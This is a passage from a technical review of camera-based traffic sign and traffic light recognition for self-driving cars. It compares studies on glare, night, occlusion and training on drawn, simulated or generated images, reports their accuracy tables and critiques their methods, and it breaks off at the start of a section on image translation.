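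Another approach is to use two cameras with different fields of view. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026) combines a 50° view with a 25° one. On the same sensor, the narrower lens makes a distant lamp appear about twice as wide. It also keeps the sun out of the image more often, since a sun 20° to one side is inside the wider view but outside the narrower one, though a light just outside the frame can still cause flare. For each image, the system uses the camera whose detector gives the higher confidence, then takes a weighted vote over five to seven images.

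Joshi and colleagues tested this on 100 short clips with added glare, rain, dirt and other faults. The second view and the voting raised mAP by 3.5 points under lighting changes and by 2.7 points under occlusion. A preprint of the study (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) gives average precision for each colour. The last column is for the complete system, which also filters the images and softens the detector's confidence.

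| Class | Clean images | Added faults | Added faults, complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 91.2% | 73.6% | 85.4% |
| Green light | 90.8% | 71.2% | 84.7% |
| Yellow light | 88.4% | 68.9% | 82.3% |
| Stop sign | 89.3% | 62.4% | 82.1% |

Scores fell less for signals than for signs, and only slightly more for yellow signals than for red. These are among the few scores that separate the colours under difficult conditions, but they are weak evidence about real glare because the faults were digital. Joshi and colleagues checked the faults by photographing printed signs in 15 physical set-ups, but none of them used lamps or took place at night. The study's two versions also give different clip lengths, one second in the journal and at least 15 seconds in the preprint, although the headline score is the same.

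Choosing the camera with the more certain detection can also fail, because a detector can be certain and wrong. An image in which a red lamp has clipped to a clean yellow may well be chosen over a noisy but correct one. If the sun is directly behind the signal, it appears in both cameras' images.

### Darkness

At night, an exposure long enough to show the road overexposes the lamp, while the unlit housing blends into the black sky. This can leave the software unable to identify the lamp's colour or its position on the signal.

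Traffic signs have the opposite problem, because they are visible only by light that falls on them. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) introduced INTSD, a dataset of 11,016 images from six districts of India, about 10,000 of them night scenes. Mishra and Lone trained a sign detector, YOLO-TS, on three sets of images and tested it at night on eight classes of sign. They also had it classify signs inside hand-drawn boxes.

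| Training images | Detection at night (mAP50) | Signs named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 5.3% | 71.8% |
| Day, plus as many night images | 91.8% | 93.9% |
| Night only | 92.1% | 96.9% |

Darkness mainly causes detectors to miss signs. After daytime training, the detector found almost nothing at night, yet it could still name most of the signs once they had been found for it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found the same pattern in a system running on a car's own computer. On rural roads without street lighting, the system's detection mAP50 was 56.6 per cent, while precision held up for the signs it did detect.

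Darkness probably does not explain all of the fall to 5 per cent, because the daytime images came from another dataset and were taken with different cameras. The recovery above 90 per cent may also be overstated. INTSD contains several images of some signs, and Mishra and Lone split the images to balance the classes, which could have put the same sign in both the training and test sets. They also discarded images in which glare or blur had made every sign unreadable.

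Lamps can be easier to detect in the dark. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) describes a detector for the blue lights of emergency vehicles. As vehicles passed, it found the light in over 91 per cent of images by day and over 99 per cent at night, and its reliable range grew from 40 metres by day to as much as 60 at night. This suggests that a lit traffic signal should also be easier to find at night. However, the system looked for only one colour and did not have to tell red from yellow.

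To recognise traffic lights at night, software must distinguish them from other bright spots. *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020) compared its NightCity dataset of 4,297 night images with Cityscapes, a well-known set of daytime street scenes. The two had similar numbers of overexposed pixels. In the daytime images these were mostly sky, which is easy to recognise, but at night they came from street lamps, headlamps and traffic lights, which are very hard to tell apart. The typical night error for traffic lights is therefore likely to be a wrong colour or a false detection, whereas for signs it is a missed detection.

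I know of no large test that separates these errors for real signals at night.

Joshi and colleagues report a night score of 51.2 per cent for an ordinary detector and 75.3 per cent for their complete system, but this score combines results for traffic signs and traffic lights. Only 80 of their 500 clips are from night drives, so the test set probably held about 16 night clips.

Paired exposures should also help here, but a signal cannot be distinguished from a tail light of the same colour in the short exposure. A map is better suited to that problem because it can be used to rule out lamps in the wrong place. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues built such a map for an avenue in Vitória, Brazil. They drove the route once with a detector and a lidar to estimate where each signal was, and a person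 then removed the mistakes and the signals for other lanes.

On later drives, the system calculates where each mapped signal within 100 metres should appear in the image. It draws a circle around that point, equivalent to 1.5 metres in the real world, and discards every detection centred outside the circles. It uses the remaining detection closest to a mapped position. If none remains, it reports "off", and the car slows down as it would for red.

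This filter lets the detector accept much less confident detections. Possatti and colleagues lowered the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.2. About four in ten detections on their local images were then wrong, but the map removed most of the false ones. On the shorter test routes, the closest the car got to any signal before first reading it correctly was 84 metres, compared with 59 metres at the stricter setting. Of the 1,025 images with a red or yellow signal on the longest route, the system read 966 correctly and 12 as green. The green misreadings were brief and occurred far from the signal.

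Possatti and colleagues left out night driving and merged red with yellow for lack of yellow examples, so their results don't show how well a map prevents confusions at night. A map would not prevent all of them, because the circle covers everything along the line of sight, including a street lamp behind the signal or the brake light of a tall truck in front of it. A map also has no information about a signal's current colour or about temporary signals installed after the map was made.

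### Flashing emergency lights

In the dark, the flashing lights of a parked police car or ambulance produce glare that changes from one image to the next. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects detection of the vehicle itself. They filmed a car with its emergency lights off and then on, using the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products, and ran four public detectors on the footage. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with the lights on, at times falling below 0.4. In one pair of images, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

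A system that ignores detections with confidence below, say, 0.5 would lose the car whenever confidence dipped below that level. Adding a tracker did not fill the gaps in any of the three versions Feldman and colleagues tried. Darkness made the swings in confidence larger. They filmed the same car ten times as evening fell, and one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in the dark. With the emergency lights off, confidence stayed high even in the dark.

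With the best of four existing programs for removing flare from photographs, one detector's average confidence was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 it had without one. Most of the programs were also too slow for driving. Feldman and colleagues therefore built their own defence, Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from each image, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night images with artificial emergency lights, examines the result. The original detector runs on the untouched image, and the system combines both sets of detections. The team tested it on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles.

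| Detector | Average confidence, before and after | Detections above 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47% → 56% |

For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone produced nearly all of the gain, with an average of 0.80. YOLOv3 became steadier, but the share of its detections scoring above 0.8 fell from 24 to 7 per cent. None of the scores reflects false alarms, so a detector that had simply become more confident about everything would also look better.

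Feldman and colleagues did not test traffic lights or the detectors that manufacturers install. The same flare could plausibly hide a traffic light near an emergency vehicle. A network that removes coloured light might also remove a lit signal, so the path that leaves the image untouched would matter even more for detecting traffic lights than for detecting cars.

### Occlusion

Better exposure or a better-trained detector cannot recover light that never reaches the camera. The effect of an obstacle depends on how much of the signal it hides and for how long. A post may hide a signal for a fraction of a second, while a truck may hide it for several seconds. Dirt on the lens stays in the same part of every image until someone cleans it off.

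When a signal is partly hidden, the usual risk is that the system misses it, or misreads the arrow or lamp position because the housing is incomplete. Joshi and colleagues found that their system began to fail once an obstacle hid more than about 55 to 60 per cent of a sign. They give no such limit for signals, where the size of the hidden area matters less than whether it includes the lit lamp. A second camera on the same car helps little when a truck is in the way, because the truck blocks both views.

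When a traffic light is briefly not visible, earlier images can supply the missing information. In *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving*, Fan, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced ViTLR, a network that uses the latest three or five images to output the position and state of each signal in the current one. They compared it with single-image detectors on 632 test clips from the German DriveU dataset and 895 from four Chinese cities.

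| Method | mAP, Germany | mAP, China | Images per second, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-image detector | 70.3% | 76.3% | 6.1 |
| ViTLR, three images | 70.7% | 79.6% | 25.2 |
| ViTLR, five images | 72.7% | 85.8% | 13.2 |

The published scores include no single-image version of ViTLR, so its lead over the other detectors may be partly due to its design. The comparison between three and five images better isolates the effect of the extra images, which added 2.0 points in Germany and 6.2 in China. Fan and colleagues also report that methods using several images did much better on partly hidden signals, but show this only in a chart.

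Both datasets contain 15 images a second, so five images span just over a quarter of a second. A truck can block the view for longer than that, and then none of the five shows the signal. Using more images did not help, because the results became unstable with six or seven. Voting over five to seven images, as Joshi and colleagues do, also delays the response to a real change by 167 to 233 milliseconds.

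A longer memory also carries a risk, because the signal may change while it is hidden. If yellow lasts three seconds, a truck that blocks the view for slightly longer can hide all of it, so the car records green and then red. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the filtering of state changes among the requirements for safe behaviour at junctions. A simple filter might reject a jump from green straight to red as a camera error, but after an occlusion the jump can be real. The filter therefore has to account for how long the signal was hidden.

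With a map, a car can still account for a signal hidden behind a truck. When a truck passed in front of a signal on one of the test routes in Vitória, Possatti and colleagues' system reported "off" rather than treating the junction as having no signal. "Off" is a safe answer but an ambiguous one, since it can also mean a missed detection, an LED between pulses or a signal without power. On the longest route, the system reported "off" for 159 of 1,923 images in which the signal was green, and a car that acted on each of those reports would have slowed down unnecessarily.

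## Can a model trained on simple drawn images read real traffic lights?

Driving datasets contain few yellow lights and few lights in strong glare. Researchers can draw training images instead of collecting more photographs. The drawing program sets each light's position and colour, so nobody has to label the images by hand, and yellow can be as common as red. The easiest images to produce are simplified ones, made from basic shapes or flat templates with no attempt at realism. Detectors trained on simplified images find and read many real traffic lights by day, but in the best-known comparison with real photographs, the average overstates how well simplified images do.

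### Signs pasted onto unrelated photographs

The method began with traffic signs, which are easy to draw because governments publish the exact designs. In *Effortless Deep Training for Traffic Sign Detection*, Torres, Paixão and colleagues (2019) pasted German sign designs onto everyday photographs from COCO, a large public image collection. They first removed photographs labelled as containing cars, traffic lights or other road objects, because any real sign in the background would have had no label and the detector would have learned to ignore it. Their program tilted, resized and blurred each pasted sign, and matched its brightness to the patch of photograph beneath it.

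A detector trained on these images found signs in real German street scenes with an mAP of 95.66 per cent. Training on real German photographs gave a score 3.39 points higher, and training on just one real image for each type of sign gave a score 9.13 points lower. The detector had to find the signs but did not have to identify their type. About half of its false alarms were other objects found on roads, such as mirrors and headlights, which are rare in the background photographs.

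In *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images*, Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020) had the detector also classify the signs, and tested it in three countries.

| Test images | Pasted signs only (mAP) | Real photographs only (mAP) | Both (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 80.28% | 85.50% | 89.64% |
| China | 83.12% | 89.28% | 92.25% |
| Germany | 91.75% | 79.50% | not tested |

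Training on pasted signs probably worked better than training on real images in Germany because the real training set was so small, with about 500 images for 43 types of sign. In Belgium, about 2,000 real images were enough to match the pasted signs, and in China about 1,250. Naming a sign that is already cropped out takes even less training data. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020) reports 95.9 per cent accuracy on real German signs for a model trained on 43 drawn signs, one of each type. People score 98.8 per cent on the same test.

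Matching each sign's brightness to its surroundings mattered more than any other step in making the training images. When Tabelini and colleagues left it out, the German score fell from 91.75 to 22.86 per cent. Leaving out the blur instead lowered the score to 55.74 per cent. Brightness matching suits a sign but not a lit signal, whose brightness does not depend on the light around it.

### From flat templates to a drawn street

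In *Deep traffic light detection by overlaying synthetic context on arbitrary natural images* (Vieira de Mello, Tabelini and colleagues, 2020), the same Brazilian group then wrote a program that draws a junction from a driver's viewpoint. The roads are flat rectangles, the poles are cylinders, and each signal is a black box with three spheres for lamps. Some lamps show an arrow or a countdown. The cars are copies of one model in random colours, with glowing tail lights so that the detector can learn not to mistake them for signals. The program picks red, yellow or green with equal probability, and calculates each signal's bounding box from its position in the scene.

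An unrelated COCO photograph fills the rest of the image, where a real scene would have sky and buildings. To vary the brightness, the program then adds a random number between −120 and 120 to the photograph's pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, and adds that same number plus 40 to those of the drawn street. It multiplies the results by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, and adds noise and blur. From 20,000 drawn scenes and 30,000 photographs, the team produced 70,000 training images with 46,432 red, 46,619 green and 47,064 yellow lights.

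They trained the same detector, Faster R-CNN, on these images, on two simpler versions and on real photographs from the German DriveU dataset. The simpler versions had traffic lights of the same sizes in the same places, but no street. The table gives the average score over six sets of real test images. The score for 3D lights alone is a range calculated from the published differences.

| Training images | Average mAP |
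|---|---|
| Flat templates on unrelated photographs | 26.78% |
| 3D lights on unrelated photographs | about 44–48% |
| 3D lights in a drawn street | 50.08% |
| Real German photographs | 45.61% |
| Drawn streets and real German photographs together | 56.63% |

Replacing the flat templates with 3D lights produced most of the improvement, adding 15 to 30 points depending on the test set. The fronts of the templates and the 3D lights were much the same, so the gain probably came from the visors, the sides of the housing and the shading. Flat templates worked far better for signs, which are flat.

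The drawn street raised mAP by only 2 to 6 points, but it greatly reduced false alarms. On images from the team's own research car, precision rose from 46.58 to 71.56 per cent, while recall fell from 58.19 to 56.88 per cent. For every 1,000 real traffic lights, the detector found 569 instead of 582, but its false alarms fell from about 667 to 226. Precision rose by at least 10 points on nearly all the test sets. Recall changed by no more than 2.5 points, except on LISA's test clips, where it fell by about 9.

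This fits the earlier result for signs, where mirrors and headlights had caused about half of the false alarms. A detector that has never seen a tail light has not learned to reject one. But part of the gain in precision may come from the confidence threshold. The team chose each detector's threshold on artificial images like those it had trained on. Images without a street contained little that resembled a signal, so the threshold chosen on them may have been too low for real roads. The choice of threshold does not affect mAP, which may be why mAP rose much less than precision.

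Vieira de Mello and colleagues also tried real street photographs as backgrounds, taken from a collection of American driving videos. When the photographs contained real traffic lights, the detector scored no more than 26.74 per cent on any test set, because those lights were unlabelled and training treated them as background. Street photographs without traffic lights worked about as well as unrelated photographs, so for this detector the missing labels did far more harm than unrealistic backgrounds.

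### Did the drawn images match real ones?

Training on the drawn streets gave scores 4.5 points higher on average than training on the real German photographs. The scores also varied less across the six test sets, with a standard deviation of 6 points compared with 18 for the photographs. But the six test sets come from only four datasets.

| Test set | Where the images come from | Yellow lights | Higher mAP |
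|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, training and test clips | San Diego, by day | 1,402 | Drawn, by 1.7 points |
| LISA, test clips only | Part of the set above | 457 | Real |
| Udacity, smaller boxes | Mountain View, by day | 199 | Drawn |
| Udacity, larger boxes | Same photographs as above | 178 | Drawn, by about 21 points |
| LaRA | Paris | 52 | Real, by 11.3 points |
| Research car | The team's own recordings | 247 | Shown only in a chart |

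Udacity counts as two test sets because its annotators labelled many lights more than once, with boxes of different sizes. The team used the smaller boxes for one set and the larger boxes for the other. The figure of 21 points is an estimate based on the mixture of drawn and real images, which beat the real images by just over 21 points on the larger boxes and scored nearly the same as the drawn images alone. Without the larger-box set, the average lead of the drawn images shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1 across the other five sets.

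A lead of 1 point is too small to mean much, particularly with so few yellow lights. Yellow makes up a third of each mAP score, and in LaRA that third is calculated from 52 labels in a single video. Many of those labels probably mark the same light in successive frames. Vieira de Mello and colleagues publish only averages over the three colours, so their results do not show whether the 47,064 drawn yellow lights made the detector better at detecting real yellow lights.

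The training used no real traffic lights, but the evaluation used labelled images from the target datasets. Some Udacity labels are much larger than the light, and a detection needs a 50 per cent overlap with the label to count. If a predicted box fits the light exactly but the label around it has 2.5 times the area, the overlap is 40 per cent and the detection counts as wrong. To correct for this, the team tried enlarging or shrinking the predicted boxes on a tenth of each dataset and kept the size that scored best. Enlarging the box in this example to 1.9 times its area would raise the overlap to 76 per cent.

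This correction cannot help a detector tell red from yellow, and the real-data detector had the same benefit, so the comparison between the two is fair in this respect. The team also set the real-data detector's confidence threshold on target images, but this doesn't affect mAP. The score of 50.08 per cent is still higher than a developer with no labelled images from the target streets could expect.

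The choice of real training images matters more. None of the public test sets comes from Germany, so the detector trained on real German images was tested on unfamiliar streets, signals and cameras. The German set also had only 2,572 yellow lights after filtering, so the team repeated images until there were about 46,500, an average of about 18 appearances per light. This repetition balances the counts but adds no new examples.

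The choice of real images can greatly affect the result, as work on traffic signs shows. *Analysis of classifier training on synthetic data for cross-domain datasets* (Cortés, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) compared a classifier trained on altered drawings of signs with others trained on photographs from several countries. The classifier trained on drawings did best across all the countries combined, but the one trained on German photographs did better on German test images. Unlike drawings, a set of photographs is tied to one place and one camera, so a model trained on it does better there and worse elsewhere.

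The results suggest that, in daylight, training on drawn streets worked about as well as training on photographs from another country. The team left out LISA's night clips, and Udacity has only daytime images. A score of 50 per cent is also far below what a car needs. At the chosen threshold, the detector missed 43 per cent of the lights in the research car's images. However, these scores are for single images, without the tracking and maps that real systems use.

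### Mixing drawn and real images

The model trained on a mixture of 70,000 drawn and 70,000 real images scored 56.63 per cent, 11 points more than the model trained on the real images alone. This result is more useful to a developer than the comparison between drawn and real images, because a developer will usually have some real images. It is also more consistent. On LaRA, the model trained on the mixture scored about 71 per cent, compared with about 64 for the model trained on real images and 53 for the one trained on drawn images.

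The order of training also mattered. Training on drawn images first and then on real ones, a procedure called fine-tuning, usually worked no better than training on real images alone. Tabelini and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning on real signs worked slightly better than mixing, with 89.89 per cent in Belgium against 89.64. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) trained a car detector on deliberately unrealistic images with random lighting and textures. After fine-tuning on real images, it performed better than a detector trained on real images alone.

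A likely explanation is that the last stage of training has the most influence. Tabelini's team fine-tuned on photographs from the country where they tested, so specialising in those photographs helped. The traffic-light detector specialised in German photographs but was tested in California and Paris.

Rendered images, made with a game engine or driving simulator, can also supplement real ones. In *Synthetic Training Dataset Generation Using a Digital Twin-based Autonomous Driving Simulator*, Jang, Li and colleagues (2024) added images from the CARLA simulator to photographs from LISA. The larger of their two detectors reached an mAP of 66.6 per cent at finding traffic lights when trained on 14,000 real images. Adding 14,000 simulator images raised this to 83.6 per cent. When the detector also had to name the colour, adding 8,400 simulator images raised its score from 75.2 to 84.8 per cent.

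They then kept the number of training images fixed and replaced real images with simulator ones.

| Training images | Finding the light (mAP) | Finding it and naming its colour (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 66.6% | 75.5% |
| Half real, half simulator | 77.1% | 64.7% |
| All simulator | 53.3% | 46.8% |

Replacing half of the photographs helped the detector find lights but made it worse at naming their colour. A smaller detector showed the same two effects, at 2 to 3 points. Varied streets may be enough to teach a detector what a signal looks like, but the recorded colour of a lamp depends on the camera, and a simulator may not reproduce that effect.

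This is only suggestive, because the scores are erratic. With real images, the detector scored higher on the harder task than on the easier one, which implies that something else differed between the two experiments. The training and test photographs also come from the same dataset, LISA, so the study does not test the detector in a new city. The results do suggest that LISA lacks variety, because increasing the real images from 8,400 to 14,000 left the colour score at about 75 per cent, while adding 8,400 simulator images to those 14,000 raised it by almost 10 points.

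### Generating yellow and unlit lights

A developer can train a network to imitate photographs of lamps instead of drawing the lamps by hand. *TL-GAN* (Wang, Ma and Yang, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the generated images become steadily harder to distinguish from real ones. Both networks also receive the intended state of the light, so the user can request a yellow light.

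The team trained the network on about a million short sequences recorded for the self-driving company QCraft, each with ten small images of a signal. Only 3.15 per cent of the labelled lights were yellow and 3.82 per cent were unlit. At first the network produced poor images of unlit lights because the data contained so few. It also changed the background when it switched a lamp off, which ruined flashing sequences, where only the lamp should change.

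The team used an error in the network's output to solve the problem. When they changed the colour setting of a red light to green, the network coloured the top lamp green and changed nothing else. The image was wrong, because real signals have green at the bottom, but the changed pixels showed exactly where the top lamp was. The team covered those pixels with an unlit lamp and used the result as a target for further training.

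A detector trained first on up to 1.44 million generated sequences, and then on the real ones, did better on all the rare states. The middle column shows the best existing method, which gives rare states more weight and samples them more often but uses no new images.

| State | Real only | Real, rare states emphasised | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 98.0% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Unlit for over a second | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.4% |
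| Flashing | 90.1% | 93.2% | 93.8% |

For unlit and flashing lights, emphasising the rare examples achieved most of the gain. For yellow, the generated images added more, but there was little room for improvement. The QCraft data had more than 43,000 yellow labels, a small share of its total but about a hundred times as many as in the Bosch training set. The study therefore shows what generated images add to a very large dataset, but not whether they can make up for having only a few hundred real yellow lights. A few hundred may not even be enough to train the network that generates the images.

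The improvement may also be slightly overstated. Wang and colleagues chose their test sequences at random, so the same signals could appear in both training and testing. The scores in the table come from using 80 per cent of the generated sequences, the best of ten amounts tried. When all the generated sequences were used, the score for yellow was 98.7 per cent. The detector also worked on crops that a map had already centred near a signal, so it never had to search a whole street.

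### Night and glare

Many researchers now use generated images to add examples of rare signs, according to *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which presents a dataset of artificial signs and warns against oversimplified signs in simulators. *Research on Driving Scenario Technology Based on Multimodal Large Lauguage Model Optimization* (2025) describes a driving model that takes both images and text. Adding artificial data to the team's own recordings raised the model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for traffic lights from 86.8 to 89.6 per cent. In *FlashLightNet*, Bani Khaled, Rahman and colleagues (2025) combined simulated clips of flashing signals with recordings from Mississippi and reached an F1 score of 96 per cent for steady and flashing lights together.

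Neither of these traffic-light scores separates night or glare from easier conditions. *Snowy Scenes,Clear Detections* (2024) adds artificial snow scenes to Bosch photographs, but snow is a different problem from darkness or glare. Lu and colleagues tested flare and overexposure, but only in altered photographs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how well a detector trained on generated traffic lights reads real ones at night or against a low sun.

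Evidence from traffic signs does not settle the question. Cortés and colleagues tested three of their classifiers on a dataset of badly distorted sign images. On the dataset's test part, the classifier trained on images from a truck-driving game had the highest precision, at 76 per cent, followed by those trained on altered drawings, at 57, and real German photographs, at 51. On the dataset's larger training part, the order was reversed, with the German photographs at 65 per cent, the drawings at 63 and the game at 55.

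Good daytime results are weak evidence of good results at night because the drawn lamps look like daytime lamps. Each is a sphere in a shade of red, yellow or green, inside a visible black housing, without the clipped centre and glow of a real lamp at night. The brightness changes in the drawn images add the same amount to every colour channel, which resembles haze, and multiply the values by at most 1.25, whereas the red lamp in the earlier clipping example turned yellow at four times its correct exposure. A program could also draw that lamp, still labelled red, by calculating its light before the sensor clips it and adding the glow from the lens.

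## How much is lost when a model trained on rendered streets meets real ones?

A game engine or driving simulator computes how light falls on a three-dimensional city, so its images look far more like photographs than a drawn junction does. The engine also labels its images automatically, down to the pixel, as a drawing program does. To measure how useful these images are for training, researchers train the same network on several rendered datasets, without any real street images, and test each version on real streets. Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five datasets this way in *RealDriveSim*, including their own.

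| Dataset | Source of the images | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTHIA (2016) | A virtual city built in the Unity game engine | 9,400 |
| GTA5 (2016) | The video game Grand Theft Auto V | about 25,000 |
| Synscapes (2018) | Separately generated scenes that imitate Cityscapes | 25,000 |
| SHIFT (2022) | The open-source CARLA simulator | 2.5 million |
| RealDriveSim (2025) | The simulator of the company Parallel Domain | 133,780 |

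SYNTHIA's developers had to build their city from signs, lamp posts and people. The GTA5 researchers used a city that a game studio had already built. They intercepted the data passing between the game and the graphics hardware, and had 25,000 labelled images within 49 hours. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) chose CARLA for *SHIFT* because they wanted to control the weather, the traffic and the height of the sun.

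### The same network on five datasets

Jadon and colleagues trained SegFormer, a network for pixel labelling, on each dataset in turn. They sampled the larger datasets so that differences in size would not determine the result. They tested it on real images from Cityscapes, which shows European streets in clear weather, and BDD100K, an American dataset with mixed weather and many night images.

Training on SHIFT gave a score of zero on riders, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles, because SHIFT has no matching labels for them. The 13-class columns leave out these six classes and are calculated from the published scores for the other 13.

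| Training images | Cityscapes mIoU, 19 classes | Cityscapes mIoU, 13 classes | BDD100K mIoU, 19 classes | BDD100K mIoU, 13 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTHIA | 33.2% | 42.0% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| GTA5 | 45.1% | 53.5% | 43.7% | 51.5% |
| Synscapes | 51.7% | 61.2% | 35.4% | 44.7% |
| SHIFT | 35.6% | 52.0% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| RealDriveSim | 47.4% | 52.5% | 38.7% | 45.9% |

Models trained on SHIFT score poorly mostly because the dataset lacks labels for some classes. On BDD100K, a model trained on SHIFT scores 9 points below one trained on GTA5 over all 19 classes, but only 1 point below over the 13 classes that SHIFT labels. Over those 13, it also beats a model trained on RealDriveSim, which is newer and more realistic.

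*DAFormer* (2021), whose training settings Jadon and colleagues followed, reports a comparable score for training on real images. The same network scored 45.6 per cent on Cityscapes after training on GTA5, almost exactly what Jadon and colleagues found, and 76.4 per cent after training on Cityscapes' own 2,975 real training images. Training on rendered images therefore lowered the score by about 25 points with Synscapes, the best of the five, and 31 with GTA5. Neither study reports a comparable real-image score for BDD100K.

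Rendering does not account for all of those 25 to 31 points, because the real training images came from Cityscapes' camera and showed the same kind of street. The loss also depends on the network. DeepLabV2, an older one, scored only 34.3 per cent after training on the same GTA5 images.

Jadon and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN detector to find eight kinds of road user. Here they replaced GTA5 with VIPER, a set of video sequences from the same game, and left out SYNTHIA. They then fine-tuned each detector on real images from the dataset they were testing on. The scores are mAP50.

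| First trained on | Cityscapes, before fine-tuning | Cityscapes, after | BDD100K, before fine-tuning | BDD100K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 9.9% | 61.7% | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| SHIFT | 14.9% | 63.0% | 9.8% | 20.9% |
| Synscapes | 44.1% | 62.6% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| RealDriveSim | 48.6% | 64.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% |

On Cityscapes, fine-tuning shrank the gap between the best and worst rendered datasets from 39 points to 3. For a developer with a few thousand labelled images from the target streets, the choice of rendered dataset hardly matters. The table includes no detector trained on real images alone, so it does not show whether any of the rendered datasets helped.

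The BDD100K detection scores look too low to trust, because a detector fine-tuned on thousands of BDD100K images should do better than 21 per cent. Sun and colleagues trained the same type of detector only on BDD100K's clear daytime images, and it scored 31.8 per cent in those conditions and 26.5 per cent in other conditions, on a stricter measure than mAP50. The two studies used slightly different classes, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

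### Why the ranking changes with the target

A model trained on Synscapes ranks first on Cityscapes but third on BDD100K, where its mIoU is 16 points lower. A model trained on GTA5 loses only 1.4 points and ranks first on BDD100K. Jadon and colleagues attribute this to the contents and layout of the streets, since Synscapes was designed to match Cityscapes and GTA5 is set in an imitation of the United States.

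The scores for individual classes fit that explanation. When the network trained on Synscapes was tested on BDD100K instead of Cityscapes, its score fell from 81 to 61 per cent on buildings, from 50 to 24 on traffic signs and from 34 to 7 on walls. It lost only 5 points on roads and gained 2 on sky. Buildings and signs differ between Germany and America, while road surfaces look much the same in both.

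Light probably played a part too. BDD100K has night and rain, and GTA5 includes bad weather, but Synscapes does not. The comparison can't separate the effect of light from that of layout. RealDriveSim had its own advantage on Cityscapes because its developers matched its virtual camera to the real Cityscapes camera in resolution, lens geometry and mounting position. Only 92 of RealDriveSim's 6,689 sequences are set at night.

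Traffic lights follow a different order from the overall score.

| Training images | Traffic-light IoU, Cityscapes | Traffic-light IoU, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTHIA | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| GTA5 | 43.2% | 38.4% |
| Synscapes | 43.6% | 26.1% |
| SHIFT | 21.6% | 37.1% |
| RealDriveSim | 31.1% | 29.8% |

SYNTHIA, the oldest and least realistic of the five, beats RealDriveSim on both targets and nearly ties with GTA5 on the American target. Evidently, a rendered dataset can look realistic overall and still be of little use for training a network to recognise traffic lights. The design of the traffic light housings may matter more than the quality of the rendering, though nobody has tested this directly. All traffic lights also count as a single class in these scores, so a network could score well without being able to tell red from green.

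### Changing only the time of day

A simulator can lower the sun without changing anything else. Sun and colleagues trained several networks on SHIFT's clear-weather daytime images and tested them on clear-weather images from other times of day. The towns, car models and cameras stayed the same, and the simulator drew traffic density from the same distribution each time.

| Time of day | Height of the sun | Pixel labelling (mIoU) | Detection (mAP) |
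|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5° to 90° | 83.6% | 46.9% |
| Dawn or dusk | −1° to 4° | 60.8% | 37.3% |
| Night | −5° to −2° | 42.8% | 15.4% |

Darkness alone cut the pixel-labelling score by about half and the detection score by about two-thirds. The networks also became badly overconfident. The average gap between the pixel-labelling network's confidence and its accuracy grew from 3.3 percentage points by day to 64.7 at night. On real BDD100K images, the same gap grew from 9.6 to 48.6 points. A system that relies on confidence to reject bad detections would therefore be least protected in the dark.

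Sun and colleagues tested whether rendered night scenes are as hard to label as real ones. They compared three datasets, training the same pixel-labelling network on daytime images from each.

| Dataset | Day (mIoU) | Night (mIoU) | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (rendered) | 59.3% | 55.1% | 7% |
| SHIFT (rendered) | 83.6% | 42.8% | 49% |
| BDD100K (real) | 47.9% | 20.6% | 57% |

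Performance drops about as much at night in SHIFT as in BDD100K, but hardly at all in VIPER, so a "night" label on a rendered dataset is a poor guide to the size of the drop. Only the light changed in SHIFT, so its match with BDD100K may mean that light causes most of the real drop, but the match could also be partly luck. When the real sun is 2° to 5° below the horizon, the sky is still fairly bright, so SHIFT's sun angles reflect how CARLA renders an evening rather than how dark a real one is. BDD100K's night images may also show different streets and traffic from its daytime ones.

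Rendered night images are more useful if they prepare a network for real nights. Sun and colleagues trained networks on real daytime images from BDD100K together with rendered SHIFT images from all hours and weather conditions. Adding 12,000 SHIFT images raised the pixel-labelling score on real images from 46.0 to 51.2 per cent in clear daylight, but only from 37.4 to 39.8 per cent in other conditions. If the rendered nights and storms had taught the network about real ones, the gain should have been larger in the difficult conditions. For detection, adding 5,000 SHIFT images raised the score in difficult conditions by about 1 point, while adding 10,000 lowered it by about 1 point. The study gives no separate figure for real night images.

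### Turning rendered frames into realistic ones

Developers can also try image translation, in which a network alters a rendered frame to look like a photograph. They keep the simulator's labels for the altered frame.

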